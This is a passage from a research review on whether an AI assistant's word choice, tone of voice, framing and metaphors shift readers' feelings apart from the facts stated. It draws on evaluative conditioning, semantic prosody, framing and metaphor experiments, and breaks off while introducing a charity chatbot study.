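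The students later rated the Pokémon from −4 to +4, and on average they rated the one that had appeared with pleasant things 0.64 points higher. The standard deviation of this difference was 2.05, so the standardized effect was about 0.31. When asked which items had appeared together, the students were no more confident about the right kind of pairing than about the opposite kind. In a second experiment with 56 women, Olson and Fazio left out six who had noticed a pairing, and found the effect in both the ratings and the Implicit Association Test. They concluded that attitudes can form without awareness of the pairings, which would be evidence for associative learning.

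### The replication and the argument over awareness

*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (Moran, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first pooled 23 earlier studies that had used the task. The average effect was 0.20, but small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with null results were never published. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.14. Twelve laboratories, including Olson's, then ran the task with 1,478 adults according to a preregistered plan.

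The replication's result depended on who counted as aware. Under the original rule, researchers excluded people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings in answer to open questions. A person who remembered that one Pokémon had appeared with nice pictures, but said nothing about the other, counted as unaware. This rule excluded about 8% of participants, and the rest showed a small effect of 0.12. Three other rules excluded between 27% and 48%, and the effect was not statistically significant under any of them.

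Olson and Fazio nevertheless saw the study as an "unqualified replication", because the effects under the four rules didn't differ significantly from one another. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, objected that this comparison is misleading because each rule includes mostly the same people. They used the original rule and a stricter version of it to divide the participants into three separate groups. The effect was 0.31 among the 110 people who described both pairings and 0.36 among the 333 who described them partly or incorrectly. Among the 1,007 who mentioned no systematic pairing, it was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.13. The small effect under the original rule therefore seems to have come mainly from people who had noticed something.

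In another analysis, Kurdi and colleagues excluded everyone who counted as aware under any of the four rules. Among the remaining 665 people, the effect was 0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10.

These are good reasons to doubt that the surveillance task changes attitudes without awareness, but the measures of awareness also have serious problems. Almost half of the participants counted as aware under a rule that few people met but as unaware under one that many people met. Under one rule, the share who counted as aware ranged from 15% at one laboratory to 74% at another. Some people may also have noticed the pairings at the time and forgotten them by the end. Others may have remembered nothing and guessed from their feelings, reasoning that a Pokémon they liked had probably come with nice things. Excluding people who guessed correctly this way would remove some of those who might show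 an effect without awareness.

The replication can't rule out a very small effect either. The upper end of the interval for people who mentioned no pairing is 0.13, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. An effect that size would be hard to see in any one person, but it could matter across an assistant's many users.

### Newer tests of awareness

Many researchers now test memory for each pairing separately, instead of classifying a whole person as aware or unaware. A participant sees each item again and says whether it was paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. If she answers wrongly for an item, the researchers treat her as unaware of that pairing.

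Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, found a flaw in this method, which relies on everyone liking what most people like. Someone with a phobia of dogs may remember that a stranger's face was paired with a puppy, answer "unpleasant", and be classed as unaware. Her dislike of the stranger then looks like an unaware effect in the wrong direction, which could hide a real unaware effect in other people. Ingendahl and colleagues estimated that, with a typical set of pictures, about 4% of people would find a supposedly unpleasant picture neutral or pleasant.

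They corrected for this bias and ran four preregistered experiments with 502 participants in total, but still found no evidence of an effect without awareness. This is more convincing than another null result with the old measure would have been, because the old measure was biased against finding the effect.

Another difficulty is that a correct answer may be a guess. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, therefore gave participants two sets of buttons. If participants felt they remembered whether an item had been paired with something pleasant or unpleasant, they used one set to report it. Otherwise, they used the other set to say whether they found the item itself pleasant. In three experiments, the results did not support an effect of pairing on liking for items whose pairing people felt they couldn't remember.

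All of these tests measure memory after the event, so they can't show directly whether a person noticed the pairing when it happened. She may have noticed it briefly and then forgotten it. Heycke and colleagues tried to prevent people from noticing by showing some cars for only about a fiftieth of a second. They found no effect for these cars in their first two experiments but some indication of an effect in the third, the only experiment they had preregistered. Stahl and colleagues also describe an earlier method, developed by Hütter and others, that detected a small effect without conscious memory of the pairings.

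The evidence suggests that the effect is much larger when people notice or remember the pairings, and that any effect when they don't is small and hard to reproduce. This favours the propositional account, although it doesn't exclude associative learning that requires attention.

Readers of an assistant's answers may still be influenced, because awareness in these experiments means knowing which things appeared together. A resident could remember that an answer described the turbines as looming without realizing that the word affected her. She can see the word in the answer, so she could easily have the kind of awareness that mattered in these experiments.

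Readers who do suspect an influence may be able to resist it. In the experiment with the two men, the more strongly participants said they had resisted the researchers' influence, the more similarly they rated the men, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.48 in the three conditions. But people whose feelings hadn't changed may have assumed they had resisted. The two main open questions in *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review by Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan, are how much control people have once they notice the pairings and how much the effect matters in everyday life.

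### From paired items to an assistant's prose

Evaluative conditioning experiments are good evidence that pairing two things can transfer a feeling from one to the other when the pairing conveys no facts about the second. They are weaker evidence that an assistant's wording has this effect, because reading an answer differs in several ways from taking part in these experiments.

Most of the experiments use unfamiliar or neutral items, but many users ask about subjects they already have views on. A 1992 experiment by Cacioppo and colleagues, which Olson and Fazio cite, found conditioning more effective when people knew little about the item. Staats and Staats did change ratings of some familiar names, but not others, and their sample was small. An answer might therefore have more influence on someone who has never thought about wind farms than on a resident who has argued about them for years.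 The Dutch survey of unfamiliar nanotechnology products is consistent with this.

An answer also contains far fewer pairings than the experiments, which paired each item with something pleasant or unpleasant between 10 and 30 times. The "loom" answer contains five loaded expressions, and only some of them describe the turbines. "Pocket" describes what landowners do, and "dies" describes the wind. A person who asks about wind power every week could see many more pairings over a year, but only if the model's wording favours the same side each time. She would also encounter other pairings in the news and in conversation, some of which would favour the turbines.

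Close reading could strengthen or weaken the effect. In the surveillance task, people who noticed the pairings showed a clear effect, and people who mentioned none showed little or no effect. Kurdi and colleagues also point to experiments in which a demanding second task prevented the effect, apparently by keeping people from taking in the pairings. A resident who reads every word may therefore be more open to influence than one who skims for the number of decibels. But she is also more likely to understand what the answer claims, and may give that more weight than the pairings.

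The most important difference is that prose usually states how things are related. A viewer who sees a Pokémon next to a cockroach has to work out the connection, if there is one. A writer can say that turbines cause something unpleasant, prevent it or have nothing to do with it. The experiments with friends and enemies suggest that readers will respond mainly to the stated relation, but the unpleasant word may still have some effect of its own. Hughes and colleagues cite research on stereotypes in which thinking of old people as good drivers worked better than rejecting the idea that they are bad drivers. Both thoughts favour old people, but the second still pairs them with "bad drivers".

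Researchers could run a similar test with an assistant's answers. One answer might say that wind power spares a region some filthy, choking smoke, and another that it gives the region somewhat cleaner, fresher air. Both describe roughly the same benefit, but the first pairs wind power with unpleasant words. If associative learning matters here, readers of the first answer should show less favourable quick reactions to wind power, even if they rate it just as highly after thinking about it. If readers respond only to what the answers say wind power does, the two answers should have similar effects, or the first might do better because it makes the prevented harm more vivid. The result would matter for many other subjects too, since an answer about vaccines, for example, can hardly avoid naming the diseases they prevent.

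## Word choice and emotional context

Some words appear mostly in pleasant contexts and others mostly in unpleasant ones. Over many years, ordinary language therefore creates pairings like those in the conditioning experiments. If readers have learned these patterns, an assistant's answers might affect their feelings even when every word seems neutral.

### Neutral words that usually introduce something bad

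*Semantic prosody* is the positive or negative colouring that a neutral word gets from the words it usually appears with. The best-known example is "cause". In *How emotion is learned*, Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020) note that "cause" and its near-synonym "produce" both score between 5 and 6 on Warriner and colleagues' scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). But people mostly use "cause" for bad things. In *Meaning and the Situated Mind*, Hauser (2017) lists the ten nouns that most often follow it in a large collection of American texts, and they include "death", "damage", "pain" and "cancer". The list for "produce" is more mixed, with "electricity" and "goods" but also "weapons".

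A word's emotional colouring can differ from the message of the sentence. "He lacks skill" is a criticism, but "lack" has a positive prosody because the things people lack are usually good. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) roughly estimated how common such words are by comparing people's ratings of 13,772 words with the average ratings of the words around them. About 2% usually appeared in clearly pleasant or unpleasant contexts that didn't match the word's own rating.

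### Outcomes that are "caused" or "produced"

Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested whether semantic prosody affects readers. They randomly assigned 405 online participants to read that ingesting a substance either "causes" or "produces" "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue". Participants then had to say whether endocrination, which doesn't exist, was good or bad. Among those who read "causes", 72.9% called it bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces". When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, the gap fell from 24 percentage points to 13.5.

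The repeat study also included outcomes that people could judge for themselves. About 99% called gall bladder infections bad, whichever verb they read, and very few called the shrinking of cancerous tumours bad. Hauser concludes that the verb matters most when readers have little else to judge by. This is plausible, but a choice between "good" and "bad" can't show whether "causes" made the infections seem slightly worse, because nearly everyone chose "bad" anyway.

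The endocrination result looks more like an inference than a feeling. The verb was one of the few clues participants had, and anyone who has read thousands of sentences containing "cause" has some reason to expect something bad after it. Participants who guessed from the verb that endocrination is harmful were forming a new belief. Participants may also have felt uneasy, but they were not asked about that.

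In another experiment, 601 people read that a politician's legislation had either "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. They estimated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much those families liked the legislation. The average was 3.0 for "caused" and 5.3 for "produced". But "additional work" can mean new jobs or new paperwork, and Hauser suggests the verb led readers to one meaning or the other. If so, the two groups had different beliefs about what the law did.

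The same problem affects an experiment with "utterly", which has a negative prosody, and "totally", which doesn't. Hauser and Schwarz report that 651 people read about a man named Daniel, whose siblings found him either an "utterly" or a "totally" changed man. Participants rated his warmth, his competence and whether the change was good. The combined rating was 0.21 lower on a standardised scale after "utterly" than after "totally". Since the sentence didn't specify how Daniel had changed, readers had to imagine it, and they may have imagined different things.

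In one experiment, some of the 607 participants read the bank slogan "we lend more than money" and others read "we loan more than money". Both verbs describe the same service, but "lend" has a positive prosody. Participants who read "lend" liked the slogan slightly more (3.21 against 2.99 on a five-point scale) and expected warmer customer service from the bank (3.52 against 3.35). This experiment came closest to measuring both a feeling and a belief, and the two changed together. However, it measured feelings about the slogan, which a person can like without caring about the bank.

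### Quick reactions

Hauser and Schwarz consider two explanations for these results. A word may work as a hint about what the writer meant, or its associations may trigger a gut response. To test the second explanation, they used a task in which people briefly see one word, then classify another, such as "happiness" or "racism", as positive or negative as fast as they can. People classify "racism" faster after "hate" than after "love", and the reverse is true for "happiness".

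In two experiments published in 2022, Hauser and Schwarz found that words with a negative semantic prosody made people faster at classifying negative words in the first experiment and negative pictures in the second. Words with a positive prosody did the same for positive words and pictures. Earlier participants had rated the two kinds of word as similarly pleasant.

People have little time in this task to think about a writer's intentions, so the results are good evidence that the effect doesn't require elaborate reasoning. They are weaker evidence about people's feelings toward a topic. Hauser and Schwarz compare the effect to a prediction, in which someone who sees "cause" expects something bad and recognises it sooner when it comes. That can happen without the person disliking anything more than before.

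It's also unclear how these words got their associations. People may react negatively to "cause" because they have so often seen it near bad things, or they may have chosen it for bad things because it already sounded slightly bad. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing words and controlling every context in which people see them.

### Learning a word from happy and unhappy stories

*Learning new words via reading* (Dong, Mak and colleagues, 2024) did this with 30 invented adjectives and 76 British adults aged 19 to 30. Participants read extracts of about 19 words from the diary of an alien who was learning English and sometimes used words from its own language. In one, the alien had a "plarous" argument with a friend, whose "plarous" words were hurtful. In another, it enjoyed a "picial" time with its family in beautiful weather. A neutral extract described a "sopable" machine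 with four wheels.

Each adjective appeared twice in each of two extracts, so participants saw it four times. A third of the adjectives appeared in positive extracts, a third in negative ones and a third in neutral ones. The researchers rotated the adjectives through these three conditions across participants, so the sound of the words can't explain differences between them.

Participants then saw each adjective on its own and typed an English word that they thought had the same meaning. The researchers looked up how pleasant these English words were in the ratings by Warriner and colleagues:

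| Extracts in which the adjective appeared | Average pleasantness of the guessed meaning (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Negative | 4.89 |
| Neutral | 5.62 |
| Positive | 5.98 |

Four encounters were enough to create a difference of about 1.1 points between the positive and negative conditions. Participants also learned something about how to use the words. When choosing one of three invented adjectives to complete a new sentence, they were right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the three options came from extracts with different emotional tones, so participants could have chosen by tone alone. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this task can't separate learning a word's meaning from learning its valence.

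A day later, participants had to say directly whether each adjective was positive, neutral or negative. They were right 42% of the time, again compared with 33% for guessing, so they had retained some knowledge of the emotional tone, though not much. They did worst on adjectives from negative extracts, at 37%, partly because they were reluctant to answer "negative", which they did only 28% of the time overall.

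Because an adjective describes something, it is hard to separate readers' feelings about it from their beliefs about its meaning. A reader who sees "plarous" next to "argument" might sensibly guess that it means "angry". The researchers calculated the pleasantness score from that guess, so the reader's belief alone could explain the low score.

The experiments by Snefjella and colleagues partly avoid this. They invented nine nouns for ordinary things such as tools, boats and musical instruments, and varied only the context. In both versions of one example, people use an unfamiliar object to dig a hole, but they are friends planting flowers in the positive version and murderers disposing of a body in the negative one. With two of the three sets of passages, readers' ratings of the invented words still took on the emotional tone of the contexts. With the third they didn't, possibly because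 the texts differed in complexity.

This is closer to affective influence, because readers can describe the tool the same way and still differ in how much they like its name. It isn't conclusive, since someone who has only read about murderers using a tool may reasonably suspect that it is a murderer's tool. Dong and colleagues also describe a later experiment with the same method in which emotional tone transferred to names for concrete things but not to names for abstract ones. If that result holds up, an assistant's style might affect users' feelings about a new policy idea less than their feelings about a new gadget.

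### Neutral words in a sad voice

An assistant that speaks can change its tone without changing its words. *Mark My Words* (Schirmer, 2010) tested whether tone of voice affects how people later feel about familiar, neutral words. Students listened to a list of such words and tried to memorise them. An actor had recorded half of the words in a neutral voice and half in an emotional one. The students then saw the words on a screen, without sound, and rated them from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

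| Emotional voice | Students | After the emotional voice | After the neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 32 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Happy (different actor) | 32 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Sad (repeat) | 48 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The differences are equivalent to about 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale. They are small, but they appeared in all three experiments after students had heard each word only once.

The students had less to infer here than in the experiments with "cause" and "produce". The words were familiar and came without a sentence, and a sad voice is no reason to think an everyday object is more dangerous. Of the experiments on wording and tone described here, this one provides the best evidence that style can change a feeling without changing a belief. Its main weakness is that the students rated the words rather than the things they refer to. Schirmer proposes that the effect extends to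 those things, but didn't test this or measure any beliefs.

In the third experiment, the students also had to remember which words from another list they had heard in a sad voice. They did only slightly better than chance, and those who remembered the tone better didn't show a significantly larger effect (correlation .09). Schirmer concludes that the effect doesn't depend on remembering the tone. That would conflict with much of the research on evaluative conditioning, in which pairings that people don't remember have little or no effect. But with 48 students, the true correlation could be as high as about .36. And because the two tasks used different words, the experiment couldn't test whether the effect was limited to words whose tone the students remembered.

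In these recordings, each student heard sad and neutral words in random order, which made the sad ones stand out. A voice assistant would probably use much the same tone for a whole answer, and a listener might attribute it to the assistant's manner instead of connecting it with wind farms. Listeners might also take a gloomy tone as a hint of bad news, as they would if a doctor used it to read out test results. Voice assistants have an advantage for researchers, who could play the same text in two tones to keep the written claims identical.

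### Topics that people already know

People's feelings about invented words and strangers such as Daniel can be influenced a lot, as can their feelings about the unfamiliar items in conditioning experiments. There is less evidence about familiar subjects.

Hauser and Schwarz asked 184 people to complete sentences such as "The workers caused…" and then rate from 1 to 7 how positive their endings were. Some sentences were about people with obviously good or bad intentions, such as aid workers or terrorists.

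| Who acted | Rating after "produced" | Rating after "caused" |
|---|---|---|
| People with neutral intentions | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| People with good intentions | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| People with bad intentions | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The verb changed ratings by 2.5 points when participants knew nothing about the actors' intentions, but by only 0.5 to 0.7 points when the intentions were obvious. Existing knowledge therefore seems to reduce the influence of wording without removing it. However, these ratings reflect what participants expected to happen, not how they felt about terrorists or aid workers.

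Hauser and Schwarz also describe a study by Hall and colleagues on a subject many people have strong views about. "Black" often appears near words about discrimination, and "African American" near words about equality. People concerned about equality donated more to organisations with "African American" in the name, while people concerned about discrimination donated more to those with "Black". Wording can evidently affect decisions about a familiar subject. But the donors may have inferred from the names what each organisation worked on, which would be a change in belief. The direction of the effect also depended on the donors' concerns, so one label wasn't simply more pleasant than the other.

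None of these experiments measured both feelings and factual beliefs about a topic that people already knew. The results on invented words apply most directly to users who ask an assistant about something they have never heard of. For someone who has never seen the term "agrivoltaics" (growing crops around or under solar panels), the assistant's answer provides all of its emotional context. An answer that uses "wind farm" four times adds only 0.4% to the encounters of someone who has already read the term a thousand times.

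### Testing "rise" and "loom"

Hauser describes two signs that valence is part of a word's core meaning. People mention it when they define the word, and no neutral synonym can replace the word without changing the message. "Cause" shows neither sign. In a pilot study, people defined "cause" no more negatively than "produce", and 38 of 40 people accepted one word as a substitute for the other. The two words may still differ in other ways. In the sentence-completion experiment, participants thought "produced" outcomes were more intentional, but the difference in positivity remained after the researchers controlled for this.

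"Loom" would probably fail this test. Most people would define it as appearing large and threatening, and replacing it with "rise" removes the threat. So if readers of the "loom" answer liked the turbines less, the word's definition would explain this better than semantic prosody. "Dies" is harder to classify because, when applied to wind, it just means "stops."

Words that are obviously loaded can also change beliefs about facts. Hauser cites a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer in which people remembered a car accident as more violent if the researchers had said the cars "smashed into" each other instead of "hit" each other. The word "drone" could similarly lead a resident to remember the turbines as louder than the assistant said they were.

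Researchers could reduce this problem by adding a pair of answers that differ only in semantic prosody. One might say that the turbines "produce" a hum, changes to the view and extra work for local firms, and the other that they "cause" these things. Based on the earlier results, the verb should matter most for the view and the work, which could be good or bad. It should matter little for bird deaths, which most people will dislike either way.

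The researchers would then need to ask what kinds of changes and work the readers expected. If readers of "cause" expected an uglier view or more paperwork, the verb would have worked as a hint. If both groups expected the same things but readers of "cause" liked the turbines less, that would be evidence of affective influence. The effect might be smaller than that of "loom", since "cause" is much milder, but readers are less likely to notice "cause" and discount it.

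## Framing, metaphor and images

Besides choosing single words such as "cause" and "produce", an assistant can choose which side of a number to report, which facts to stress and what to compare a topic to. Researchers call all three choices *framing*, but some of them change the facts a reader gets as well as the style.

### Which changes keep the facts the same

| Change | Wind farm example | Are the facts the same? |
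|---|---|---|
| Equivalent descriptions | "The turbines turn 80% of the time" or "The turbines stand still 20% of the time" | Yes |
| Emphasis | An answer about rent and clean electricity, or one about noise and dead birds | No, unless both answers contain every fact |
| Metaphor | "A crop of turbines" or "an army of turbines" | The stated facts are, but the comparison may suggest others |
| Picture | Turbines at sunrise or under a storm cloud | Only if neither picture shows anything new about turbines |

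Equivalent descriptions are safest for a test of style because readers can work out one from the other by subtracting 80 from 100. Emphasis is the least suitable because if one group of residents reads about rent and another reads about dead birds, any difference in their feelings could come from what they learned.

Metaphors and pictures are harder to classify. "An army of turbines" literally means only that there are many turbines, but a reader may expect more to follow. A photograph of a turbine beside a house gives factual information about the turbine's size. The colour of the sky behind it has nothing to do with turbines, so researchers could vary the sky and keep the rest of the picture the same.

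### Lean beef and fatty beef

*How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) describes the classic experiment on equivalent descriptions. People rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The label made less difference when they also tasted the meat.

Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which a rating combines several pieces of information according to their weights:

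rating = (sum of each weight × value) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Suppose a shopper scores minced beef in general at 50 out of 100, a "lean" label at 80 and a "fat" label at 40. If her general opinion and the label count equally, she rates the beef 65 when it is labelled "lean" and 45 when it is labelled "fat", a gap of 20 points. She then tastes it, scores the taste at 70, and gives it twice the weight of either her general opinion or the label. Her ratings become 67.5 and 57.5, so the gap shrinks to 10 points. These numbers are invented, but experience can reduce the effect of wording in this way without anyone deciding to ignore the wording.

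If the model applies to wind farms, a resident who has stood under a turbine should respond less to an assistant's wording than a resident who has never seen one. This prediction fits the results for "causes" and "produces", where the verb mattered least when people could judge the outcome for themselves.

Piñon and Gambara (2005) pooled framing experiments in *A Meta-analytic Review of Framing Effect* and found a fairly small average effect for descriptions of this kind.

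Readers can still form different beliefs from the same facts. If a butcher writes "lean", a shopper may reasonably guess that the beef is leaner than usual. This is called information leakage. Researchers could reduce it by giving the usual figure in both versions. If both answers about the turbines add that the figure is typical, readers no longer have reason to infer from "turn 80% of the time" that these turbines are unusually reliable.

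### AI summaries of benefits or harms

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested emphasis in a setting close to everyday use of AI. In a preregistered experiment, they showed 2,004 American adults an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

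Most participants also saw an "AI overview" of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write each one about only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the same twelve results without an overview.

Participants then rated the topic on three scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which together measured their attitude. They also reported how likely they were to act on it, for example by drinking raw milk, and answered one question about restrictions. All the scales had six points, with these average results:

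| Summary | Attitude | Intention | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3.81 | 3.59 | 2.25 |
| None | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.18 |
| Harms | 3.05 | 3.10 | 1.84 |

Policy views moved towards the summaries, according to Xu and colleagues, so a lower policy score presumably means more support for restrictions.

The benefit and harm summaries each moved attitudes by almost 0.4 points compared with the control group, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The standardised effects were 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms. For intentions and policy views, only the harm summaries had a significant effect (0.21 and 0.23). The difference between benefits and harms was not significant, so this is weak evidence that harms are more persuasive.

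Placement mattered less. Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points, an effect size of 0.17. Making the same move with a benefit summary raised them by 0.15 points, a change that could be due to chance. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

These effects are large enough to matter for a search engine with many users, but they don't show the effect of style alone, because the summaries differed in content. For raw milk, the benefit summary covered helpful bacteria and a lower risk of asthma, while the harm summary covered paralysis, kidney failure and bird flu. Xu and colleagues point out that the summaries drew only on the search results, which the control group saw too. But people spent only about a minute and a half on the page, and many probably didn't take in all twelve results, so they could have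 learned something from a summary that they would otherwise have missed.

The experiment also can't show whether feelings, beliefs or both changed. The researchers describe their three outcomes as "belief-based", but they didn't ask about specific facts, such as whether raw milk can carry *Salmonella*, or about emotions, such as disgust or worry. Someone who rated raw milk as more "harmful" after reading about kidney failure may have learned something, come to dislike raw milk, or both.

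Benefit summaries influenced attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic, in line with the research on invented words and unfamiliar products. Harm summaries showed no such pattern. But participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which may have affected how familiar they felt.

To test style, this experiment would have to put the same benefits and harms in both summaries, in the same order, and vary only the wording. If the gap between the two groups then nearly disappeared, the original effect would probably be due to the selection of facts.

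### Crime as a beast or a virus

Metaphors make it easier to hold the stated facts fixed, because a writer can often change the comparison by changing one word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report described crime either as a wild beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. Participants then wrote what Addison should do.

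Readers of the "beast" report were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals and passing tougher laws, while readers of the "virus" report were more likely to suggest looking for root causes, reducing poverty and improving education. In a separate survey, people had proposed similar remedies for a real beast (hunt it and cage it) and a real virus (find its source and prevent its spread).

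Four further experiments tested how the metaphor worked:

- Changing only one word, "beast" or "virus", still affected people's proposals.
- When people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either word, their proposals didn't differ.
- The metaphor affected what people wanted to investigate next, such as schools or the police force.
- It had no such effect when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first.

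The experiment with synonyms separates the effect of a word from the effect of using it as a description. In evaluative conditioning, a negative word near a topic can be enough to change feelings about it, but in this experiment, having "beast" in mind did not change people's proposals about crime. The researchers didn't measure feelings, however, so people may have come to feel differently about crime without proposing different remedies.

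When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, participants generally pointed to the crime figures. In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own (*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 2013). The metaphor still affected their answers, and very few thought it had been important.

### Replications of the crime experiments

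*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) identified three weaknesses in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's research. The report that participants read contained other phrases that suited both metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", so the effect might not have come from one word. The study had no neutral version to show whether "beast" or "virus" had made the difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also hadn't asked participants what they thought before reading.

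Steen and colleagues added a version in which crime was a "problem" and versions without the supporting phrases. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. In the first two, they also measured opinions beforehand. None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers therefore recruited enough people for the fourth to detect a small effect, which they calculated would take at least 967, and this makes the null result much harder to dismiss.

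In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion about crime had shifted. After updating their information about how people saw the issue, they ran two new experiments and again found an effect. Such shifts make the effect harder to measure, because a metaphor has little room to make a solution more popular if nearly everyone already favours it. But researchers who adjust their materials after a failed replication also have more chances to find an effect.

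Pooled results on metaphor in general are more favourable. Hauser cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Sopory and Dillard, which found that metaphors reliably make messages more persuasive when the topic is familiar and the message introduces a single new comparison early on. The need for early placement fits the finding that "beast" and "virus" had no effect at the end of the report. But the meta-analysis is older than all the crime experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over them.

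The effect of a one-word metaphor on policy views is probably small where it exists, and it may depend on the issue and the year. It is also weak evidence about feelings. Beasts and viruses are both unpleasant, so any bad feeling that spread from the word to crime would have been similar whether people read that crime was a beast or a virus. The two words differ more in the beliefs they suggest about the causes of crime and its cures.

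To test how a metaphor affects feelings, researchers would need two metaphors that suggest the same facts but differ in valence. An assistant might describe the turbines as standing on the ridge "like candles on a cake" or "like crosses in a graveyard". Both describe thin, upright objects standing close together, and neither implies anything about noise, rent or birds. Readers might still infer from the graveyard that the turbines are dangerous, so researchers would also have to ask them how dangerous they think the turbines are.

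### Cancer as an enemy

A metaphor can make a topic sound worse without having the effect its author wants. Campaigns often call cancer an enemy in the hope that people will do more to "fight" it. Hauser and Norbert Schwarz suspected that this could backfire, because much cancer prevention involves cutting down on things like alcohol and red meat, and people don't associate fighting an enemy with holding back.

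In their first experiment, 64 people read about cancer and listed what they would do to avoid it. For half of them, the text included the words "hostile" and "invasive", and the researchers asked how they would "fight against" cancer instead of how they would reduce their risk. These people listed fewer things to cut down on than the other half did (effect size 0.66), and the number of healthy things they said they would do wasn't significantly higher.

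The second experiment used a message about bowel cancer with the same facts in every version, including the number of deaths worldwide. One version included the phrase "an enemy uprising", another the word "imbalance", and a third used neither metaphor. The 313 participants rated their intentions from 1 to 7:

| Intention | Enemy | Imbalance | No metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alcohol, red meat and fatty food | 3.69 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
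| Eat fruit, vegetables and fibre | 4.92 | 5.33 | 4.89 |
| Have medical tests for cancer | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| Accept treatment if diagnosed | 5.78 | 5.80 | 5.48 |

The enemy metaphor lowered the intention to limit harmful habits by about half a point, an effect size of 0.29. It had no significant effect on the other three intentions. In a third experiment, with 176 students, the result for harmful habits was similar but just short of statistical significance (p = .056). The imbalance metaphor raised the intention to eat healthily in the second experiment but not in the third, where it lowered the intention to limit harmful habits.

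The third experiment also tested a remedy. Some students read that harmful habits weaken the body's ability to "fight" cancer, so that giving up those habits fit the metaphor. Among students who had read the enemy message, this seemed to bring the intention to limit such habits back up to that of students whose message had no metaphor, but no higher. The evidence for this was weak too.

The metaphor affected only people's intentions to take precautions that don't look like fighting, which suggests that it changed which precautions seemed to fit the problem. If it had worked mainly by making cancer more frightening, it should have made people more willing to take every kind of precaution. But the researchers measured intentions, so readers may also have become more afraid of cancer without planning to do anything more about it.

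The result suggests that an evaluation of an assistant should not judge a metaphor by its valence alone. A program that counts unpleasant words would flag the message as negative because it contains "enemy" and "hostile", but that score would not show that the message would make people less willing to give up red meat.

### AI that "thinks"

People often describe AI in human terms, writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that such language makes readers overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using reading packets of seven to eight pages based on published articles.

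Some packets were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others were about recommendation systems, which suggest videos or products. The researchers wrote two versions of each packet with the same substance. In one, they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI.

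The researchers analysed answers from 815 American adults, who gave their views before and after reading. The questions included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will match human doctors within 10 to 20 years, and whether AI is good for society.

The analysis used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as under the alternative. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small.

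With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of human-like language, and the other was inconclusive. But the extracts about danger made people think worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). People's views could evidently change in one sitting, which makes the lack of an effect from human-like language more convincing. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may be more sensitive to a text's substance than to its style.

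The editing wasn't perfectly neutral. In the human-like packet about recommendation systems, the systems strongly influence what people buy, while in the plain one, companies use the systems to strongly influence purchases. The plain wording could have led readers to blame companies more, but the data favoured no effect on how much they blamed developers.

This experiment comes closer than the others on framing to testing whether style leaves factual beliefs unchanged. The question about doctors, for example, concerns a prediction that could turn out to be true or false. But the experiment can't test whether style changes feelings, because the researchers didn't ask how people felt about AI. Human-like language might have made readers fonder of AI, or more uneasy about it, without changing their answers.

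Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could matter if people encounter such language repeatedly. Human-like words aren't especially pleasant or unpleasant, so the results provide little evidence about word pairs such as "rise" and "loom".

### A charity chatbot with pictures of polar bears

Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, studied emotional language and pictures together. They recruited 344 previous charity donors in Britain and the European Union to chat with a GPT-4o bot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity.

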